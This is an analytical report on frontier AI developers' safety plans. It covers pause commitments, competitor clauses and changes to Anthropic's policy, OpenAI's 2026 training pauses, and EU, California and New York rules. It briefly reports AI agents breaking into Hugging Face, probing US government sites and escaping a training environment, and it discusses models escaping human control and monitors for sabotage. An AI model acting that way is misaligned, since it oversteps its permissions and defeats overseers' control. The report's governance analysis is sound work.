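Evidence from workplace safety suggests that a written procedure does more good when inspectors check whether people follow it than when they only check that it exists. Since 1991, California has required employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff et al., RAND Corporation, 2012) found that inspectors most often cited employers simply for lacking the document, which brought an average fine of about $150. In about 5% of inspections, they found that an employer had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate accidents.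 Injuries at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years.

A procedure that works in a trial can disappoint when it becomes compulsory, as happened with surgical checklists. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. Ontario later made its hospitals report publicly how often they used checklists. David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that deaths at 101 of the province's hospitals had gone from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, even though hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations. Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, so there was less room for improvement. Many surgical teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was supposed to start. A checklist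 is more prescriptive than a planning requirement, but AI developers could face the same problem when a practice spreads from enthusiasts to everyone else.

These studies all measured harms that happen often enough to count. Nobody will be able to compare 31,000 AI developers in the same way, or wait to see whether those that publish Risk Reports cause fewer catastrophes. The studies make it plausible that a serious internal search for hazards would find some that the company had missed, but they can't show how much that reduces the chance of a rare disaster.

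### How a safety case became paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had escaped and most probably ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find this kind of danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, which did most of the work, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but the Ministry of Defence accepted the safety case as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without properly reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and that those involved had lost the best chance to prevent the accident.

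On paper, the procedure had most of what a modern AI safety plan requires: a structured argument, an author with detailed technical knowledge, a customer who had to accept the work, and an independent reviewer. Haddon-Cave thought it failed largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. They treated the safety case as documentation of that belief, so they had little reason to look for evidence against it.

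Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion, and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted partial remedies for the same problem. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", and OpenAI assigns someone to find faults for a dissenting report. Both are worthwhile, but neither would have helped much on the Nimrod if the people receiving the criticism hadn't read it.

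The Nimrod's reviewers didn't do their jobs properly, but the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows that conscientious review can also fail. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. The company first recommended against launching. After NASA officials challenged this advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. A seal failed the next morning and seven people died. NASA had obtained the contractor's approval, as its procedure required. The engineers had identified the danger in time but had no authority to stop the launch.

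### What turns a procedure into a test

A procedure becomes a test when the company states what the evidence must show and gives someone the power to decide that it doesn't. For example, an AI developer could write: "We will not continue a training run unless a reviewer finds, with 95% confidence, that our monitors detect at least 99% of attempted sabotage in an agreed set of trials." The detection rate is still only a proxy for risk, and the trials might be poor, but the reviewer could refuse without having to win an argument about whether the company's case is "strong". If no number makes sense, the company could publish examples of arguments it would reject, which would at least narrow the meaning of "strong".

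The power to refuse matters most when refusal is expensive. OpenAI would give that power to insiders, who may be responsible for the project they are reviewing. If a run needed approval from three reviewers, each with a 30% chance of approving an unsafe run, and their mistakes were independent, only 2.7% of unsafe runs would get through. But reviewers who read the same case and work for the same company will often make the same mistakes. At Anthropic, by contrast, outsiders can criticise a decision but can't prevent it.

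A veto also affects who gets the job. A chief executive might appoint a cautious, independent person as an adviser, but choose someone more accommodating if the post carried the power to halt a valuable project. The company might then learn more from the adviser without a veto than from the more accommodating person with one. The answer is to have someone other than the chief executive choose who gets the post, as Anthropic partly does by requiring the trust to approve its outside reviewers.

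Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without losing their jobs. At about the time it published its guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny knowingly going beyond their jobs and say the company was still developing the relevant policies. They warn that colleagues are now afraid to speak and are "left guessing where the line is".

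Outsiders can't tell from these two accounts whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, the researchers' request for clear written rules on working with outside experts is sensible. If staff don't know what they may say and to whom, anyone writing a dissenting report has a reason to soften it. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy and to let them report anonymously, but this promise doesn't cover disagreement alone about whether a model is safe.

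Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to withdraw from its work with outside auditors. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A nuclear operator needs a licence from a regulator before it can start a reactor, so someone outside the company can refuse. OpenAI accepts the comparison as an aspiration, but points out that safety cases for AI are harder to make rigorous because new abilities bring new complexity. That is a reason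 to expect weaker safety cases for AI, which makes it more important who judges them.

Publication lets outsiders check the reviewers' judgment. Anthropic discloses where it has redacted a public report and shares the complete version with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public one misleads. A company could also publish how often its reviewers reject a safety case. If twenty safety cases in a row passed on the first attempt, the training teams might be excellent or the reviewers might be lenient, and readers would need the dissenting reports to tell which.

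## What follows a failed test: pauses, competitor clauses and rewritten policies

A test constrains a company only if failing it changes what the company does. Most leading developers still promise to hold back a model that fails, but they decide for themselves whether it has failed, and some may relax their standards if a rival is less careful. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful company paused alone. This argument is weakest when the company's own model is very dangerous, which is when a pause clause would apply.

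### Which plans promise to stop

The table separates clauses in which the company "will" stop from those in which it only "may". It covers the current plans of the five leading developers and the plans Microsoft and Amazon had in 2025.

| Company | When the clause applies | What the company stops | "Will" or "may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Development | Will |
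| OpenAI | Safeguards don't "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Deployment | Will |
| Meta | A critical-risk model lacks sufficient mitigations | Development and deployment | Will |
| Google DeepMind | The responsible body hasn't found the residual risk acceptable | External deployment | Will |
| xAI | xAI hasn't determined that the risks are acceptable | Development, sale and use | Will |
| Microsoft | Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Will |
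| Amazon | A model past a threshold lacks appropriate safeguards | Deployment | Will |
| Anthropic | Either of two situations that depend on competitors | Development and deployment | Will |
| Anthropic | Any other situation | Possibly development, deployment or both | May |

Nearly every clause uses the word "will", so the plans differ more in what triggers the clause and how much the company must then stop. Google DeepMind could keep developing a model that it had judged too risky to release, whereas OpenAI would have to stop work on a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for it.

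### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first plan, from September 2023, matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The plan's testing rules included the sixfold buffer and a requirement to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. An auditor with access to the company's records could have checked that figure.

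Even under this version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent.

Version 2, from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but made it less exact. Anthropic replaced fixed tests with an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, dropped the 1% rule, and described its safeguards by what they should achieve instead of listing them. It also allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three. The longer interval was sensible, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

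Version 2 of Anthropic's policy made the exception much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also promised to press the US government to act in that case. A careless competitor is far more likely than the earlier condition, a reckless actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic's promise therefore already depended on other companies' behaviour well before version 3.

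Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) nevertheless required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic also said it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", though it hadn't yet specified what the next level, ASL-4, would involve.

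Nine months later, in version 3.0, it turned many of these requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. The table compares version 2.2 with the current version, 3.4.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No training or deployment of a potentially catastrophic model unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" | No general rule; delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
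| Models that could do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| Models that dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Similar security recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises research towards it |
| Help with the most advanced chemical and biological weapons | ASL-4 expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
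| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, with no threshold | No threshold |

The last row means that if Anthropic built a model with Astra's hacking ability, that ability alone would not cross any threshold in its policy. Under OpenAI's plan, the same ability was a reason to halt development.

Some later revisions tightened the policy, at least in part. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. In May, it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The original threshold required weapons that could do damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. However, the model must now be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give a team significant help. A model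 could therefore cross either version of the threshold without crossing the other.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on what its competitors do. For example, it promises to publish its Risk Reports and to keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as its current ones. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund point out that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't keep its unconditional promises.

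The promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
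- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay as needed until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay". This applies whether or not anybody has a highly capable model.

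These promises don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it can't tell how careful the others are. Suppose it has four close competitors, and for each there is a 70% chance that the company is careful and Anthropic can confirm it. If these chances are independent, there is only a 24% chance that Anthropic could confirm that all four are careful.

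Anthropic's duty to delay could also end before its model is safe. If the company had a six-month lead and needed nine months to make the model safe, waiting would use up the lead, and the duty would lapse about three months too early.

In other situations, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", which commits it to no more than thinking about it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the general pause

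Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to regret keeping it.

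The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to misjudge its own models, because it might have had to buy very costly safeguards or stop work if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold. Williams and Freund list this among the justifications for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, defended the change at length.

Under any pass-fail criterion, the more a company stands to lose by failing a test, the more pressure its testers are under to find a pass. Removing the penalty relieves that pressure but also defeats much of the test's purpose. A better remedy is to have somebody outside the company run the test or judge the result.

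Anthropic also had trouble specifying safeguards and thresholds far in advance. A company that commits to one demanding measure, such as protecting its models from theft by states, may neglect ordinary security weaknesses that matter more. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's view that security at RAND's level 5 isn't currently possible, so a company that had to reach it before continuing might be stopped for years. The repeated revisions to the threshold for automated research suggest that Anthropic couldn't say precisely where it was supposed to stop.

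These are good reasons for better thresholds and more realistic safeguards, but they don't by themselves justify having no general duty to stop. The case for having no such duty depends on the claim about competitors.

### The dispute over version 3

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was stronger than it was. Karnofsky says the company is moving away from "implied unilateral commitments", while others maintain that its commitment was firmer than that. The text of version 2.2 partly supports the critics, since Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote also gave Anthropic a way out if competitors were careless. Williams and Freund conclude that many people took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

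They were initially rather negative about the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is unacceptably high and defends deploying the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own plans without adding anything in return.

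Their view improved as they looked more closely. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway and had not weakened any safeguard already in place. They saw three options for the company: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exit, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third. Using the exit would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even if this wasn't true.

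Honesty is better than a promise the company doesn't intend to keep, but Anthropic could have promised to stop for a fixed period, such as 60 days, whenever a model failed a test, and to publish its reasons before starting again. That would have limited what Anthropic lost by stopping, and critics could have checked whether it kept its word. Williams and Freund themselves suggest some less demanding unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic deploys a model above a certain level of ability.

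They also argue that, if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. This fits Anthropic's policy, which says that outside bodies should ideally judge every leading developer's safety arguments. Karnofsky replies that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". The Future of Life Institute evidently didn't think this justified the changes in version 3.0, since it advised Anthropic to reverse them.

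### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

A company that pauses alone increases the total risk only if the pause adds more risk from other companies' models than it removes from its own. Suppose a careful company's models add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and two rivals' models add 0.3 points each, for a total of 0.7. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 0.6. The rivals might become more dangerous because they take its customers or lose the benefit of its safety research, but the pause does harm only if their combined risk rises by more than a sixth.

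Now suppose the careful company's new model fails its safety test and would add 0.6 points. The rivals' risk would have to double before the pause did any harm. Anthropic's argument is therefore strong when its own models are fairly safe and it has no need to pause, but much weaker when they are dangerous.

Anthropic could answer that these numbers cover only one year. If the careful company falls behind permanently, a careless one may be first to build much more powerful systems, and that could matter more than anything the careful company's current model might do. This worry is reasonable for a pause that lasts years, but much less convincing for a pause of a few weeks, which would use up only a small part of most leads.

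What the company stops also matters. A developer can delay a release, or stop training more capable models, while its safety researchers continue to study existing models. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, it gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems where work could resume. Anthropic's fear of losing its ability to do safety research applies mainly to a pause long enough for its models to become outdated or its income to run out.

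Every company can also make this argument about itself. OpenAI also wants shared rules so that cautious developers aren't left behind, and presumably considers itself one of them. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, all five will carry on, even though at least four of them are wrong.

A pause can also influence people outside the company. Williams and Freund think it would credibly signal that the risks are serious and could prompt action on the collective problem. But a company may lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons. The later laboratory trial found that AI models from that period gave novices no significant benefit. If Anthropic had paused alone,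 governments might well have dismissed the pause as a false alarm.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After OpenAI announced its first training pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping altogether, which supports Anthropic's prediction that rivals would carry on. But OpenAI released Astra about two weeks after announcing the pause, so a short pause didn't stop it from competing.

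### How competitor clauses work

Under its April 2025 plan, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders would find the announcement the easiest of these conditions to check and the judgement about overall risk the hardest.

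Meta's plan requires it to stop developing a critical-risk model, but a rival's release could remove that duty. Whether a model is critical-risk depends partly on whether deploying it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which it wouldn't if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. Meta could then class its model as high-risk, unless continued development alone could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It could keep developing a high-risk model, but would still need sufficient safeguards before deploying it.

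Google DeepMind needs no separate exit, because it already counts only the risk that its own release would add.

Competitor clauses can lower standards one step at a time. Suppose company A requires its filters to stop 99.8% of attacks. Company B then releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 95%. Company A relaxes its requirement to 96%, which is still stricter than B's but lets through 20 times as many attacks as before. Company C then decides that 95% is normal. If B later improves its filters, attackers can move to A or C, whose filters are now weaker.

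The drift is harder to notice when companies measure risk against a baseline that moves. If each new model is allowed to add up to 10% to the existing risk, eight releases can more than double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), even though every release passed. A company can prevent this by keeping the baseline constant. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its High biology threshold, and Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the AI models of 2023 for its novel-weapons threshold. A company could also make any relaxation expire as soon as the rival fixes or withdraws its model.

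### When marginal risk is a fair defence

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard does little good if criminals can easily get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that coaches people through making a pathogen, a company that withholds an equally capable model may prevent almost no attacks, while doctors and vaccine researchers lose a useful tool. Strict filters could also push some legitimate users towards the unprotected model.

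This is a good argument if the two models are equally capable and equally easy to get. It gets weaker if the new model is cheaper or easier to use, or reaches many more people. A small improvement in reliability might also matter a great deal to an attacker who has to complete ten difficult steps.

The argument is much weaker for misalignment. A criminal needs only one source of help, so a second may add little. But if two companies each run a model that might escape human control, either could escape. A rival's dangerous model doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to cause harm, and the two risks roughly add up. A company should therefore not relax its standards for controlling its own models because a competitor has.

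Anthropic partly addresses the problem by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This promise and the required approval by its board and the trust make the exit more visible and slower to use, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic may no longer use it.

### OpenAI's training pauses

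OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in 2026, both times without publishing a numerical limit that a model had exceeded.

The first pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It allowed each kind of work to resume only after checking it. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its plan required.

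OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the fullest account of a pause. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold at publication. Some Astra training continued because it met the new security requirements.

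Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and noted that its plan had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. This is some evidence that a threshold described in words can change what a company does, but OpenAI had also just had a serious security incident and might have paused without any plan.

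OpenAI also adopted a small pause rule, stricter than most of its larger promises. If its monitoring finds that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system alerts several teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". As in Anthropic's version 2.2, uncertainty is a reason to pause. The rule would be stricter still if the activity stopped automatically.

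OpenAI paused again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. OpenAI later linked the September pause to an agent that had escaped from a closed training environment, and said that stopping had come "at a real competitive cost".

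These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes restrain itself without a numerical risk threshold, and they were too expensive to be merely symbolic. But because OpenAI never stated how low the risk had to be before a pause could end, outsiders can't tell whether it restarted too soon. Less cautious leaders could have felt confident a week earlier on the same evidence and restarted then without breaking the promise.

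### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

By September, OpenAI's leaders were asking other developers to slow down too. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed, and called for voluntary slowdowns (Outlook Business, *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*). Chief executive Sam Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. Government support was also uncertain, as President Trump said in the week of the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

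On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep people in control while companies continue to build smarter AI. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

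If every leading developer had to stop at the same point, a careful company wouldn't fall behind the others by stopping. That would address the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. A shared stopping point would also limit the use of competitor clauses, since no participant could cite another's lower standard.

OpenAI's proposal suggests two parts of a pass-fail criterion: a quantity to measure and a rough decision to attach to it. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen if one didn't.

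The suggested quantity is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity is easy to calculate exactly, but it's a very indirect measure of danger. The score depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so companies would need a common test. Extra training on hacking tasks, or better tools, could make a model much more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer could also deliberately make its model worse at predicting the test text without reducing its dangerous abilities.

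OpenAI's idea for where to set the first threshold is more promising. Constantin reports that OpenAI thinks it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers could test this by having models misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitors notice. They would then have to agree on how many misses count as a failure.

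## What the law requires plans to state, and what can be enforced

The European Union and California both regulate safety plans, but neither sets a maximum level of risk or requires a company to state one as a number. In the EU, a company has to justify the level it chooses, and a regulator can challenge the justification. In California, a company can choose almost any standard, but the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

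### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the catastrophic risks in safety plans. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission describes its Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

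The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the Code that deals with these risks. It sets out a procedure for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable:

1. For each risk, the company defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. The company describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies why this keeps risks acceptable.
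3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
4. It applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that somebody gets round.
5. It continues to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

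CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company itself chooses what level of risk is acceptable. The level doesn't have to be a number, because the Code accepts estimates in words. One of the Code's examples combines a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high". Another provides a format for figures, with blanks for a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

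The tiers have to be measurable, but they are based on a model's abilities, not the risk that remains after safeguards. The plan needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards the company would add at each tier. A company could name an exact virology score at which its filters must improve without stating what share of attacks the filters must stop.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* and CSET stress that companies must define their tiers in advance. A company can revise its plan later if it records how and why. Within five business days of confirming the revision, it must give the full new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

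The Code's rule about when to proceed is stricter than the rules in most voluntary plans. It covers development and internal use as well as release, and it has no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, though a company could try to cite its rivals when explaining what it considers acceptable. The Code is more lenient about theft. It exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one.

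xAI's current acceptance clause repeats the Code's rule about proceeding almost word for word. The company therefore replaced two numerical limits with a sentence that the Code's drafters had written. Nothing in the Code required that, since tiers may include "other suitable metrics" and xAI could have kept its numbers alongside the new sentence. Other companies also have ready-made wording available. METR has published a template safety plan, drawn mainly from the Code, with its own section on accepting risk.

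OpenAI's promise to document the conditions that might invalidate its justification for a model also follows the Code, which requires companies to report those conditions. But companies send the full report to the AI Office and publish only a summary, so the office may see a usable test that the public doesn't.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

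These powers could put pressure on a company with a vague plan. The AI Office can read the unredacted plan, test the model and conclude that the company's idea of acceptable risk is too lax. Critics of a voluntary plan can reach the same conclusion, but they can't order the company to act. The office would still have no official figure to cite, and the company could reply that the Code lets it choose the acceptable level of risk and describe its estimates in words. The two could easily end up disputing what "appropriate" means.

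Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Just before its enforcement powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

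### What SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law does not cover models trained with less computing power, even if they are dangerous.

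The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a plan must cover. Three come close to an acceptance criterion. These require a company to describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews those safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Other subjects include outside assessment, security and the response to serious incidents.

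The company has to describe only how it "approaches" each subject. It doesn't have to state a risk tolerance, and the law sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law specifies no probability. A company could probably cover the review of safeguards with a sentence such as "Our leadership decides whether the safeguards are adequate."

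California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its plan, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith
- fails to follow its own plan.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these fines. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For any company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. Under the EU's 3% rule, a company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million.

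An earlier draft would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to pass an audit. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Since outsiders can't see most of what a plan covers, these reports may be the most likely way for the state to learn of a breach.

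A company can also lawfully lower its standard. If it makes a material change to its plan, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The table shows how far each set of rules supplies the five parts of a pass-fail criterion.

| Part | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Measurable tiers of ability | Thresholds that the company defines |
| Limit on risk | The company chooses and justifies it | None required |
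| Method and confidence | State-of-the-art estimates, in numbers or words, with a safety margin | The company describes its own |
| Decision | No development, release or use unless the risk is acceptable | Whatever the plan promises |
| Judge | The company, subject to the AI Office | The company, unless the Attorney General sues |

### New York's abandoned limit

New York came closer to limiting risk itself. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is no more exact than "acceptable", but courts would have decided what it meant, as they do in negligence cases.

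Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The final act drops the ban and relies on published plans and incident reports. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so repeat violations can be fined more heavily than in California. Like California's law, it lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

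### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. Company A promised not to deploy unless its filters stop 99.8% of attacks, but it deployed with filters that stop 99.5%. Company B promised "appropriate" filters, and its filters stop 90%. Company A has broken its plan and could face a fine under SB 53. Company B probably hasn't broken its plan, although its filters let through 20 times as many attacks.

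A lawyer protecting either company would therefore recommend B's wording. The rule against misleading statements doesn't remove this incentive, because a company with a vague plan can truthfully say it follows the plan.

The incentive has limits. Company A breaks its promise only if it deploys a model that failed the test, so it can avoid a fine by delaying deployment. Exact promises are riskier for models already in use, because a new jailbreak could push a filter's performance below the promised level overnight. A careful company could instead promise to fix or withdraw the model within a set time.

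The fine is also small for companies of this size. They may worry more that a clear breach would damage their reputation or help someone suing them over actual harm. Those worries would exist without SB 53, and most plans were already vague before it passed, so the law can't be the original cause of the vagueness. xAI's history is inconclusive because the company kept its numerical limits when it first revised its plan for SB 53 and deleted them only later.

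### Separate plans for the law

Some companies now have one plan for regulators and another for their voluntary promises. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI followed in May 2026. If only the compliance document counts as the company's plan under SB 53, California can't fine the company for breaking the voluntary one.

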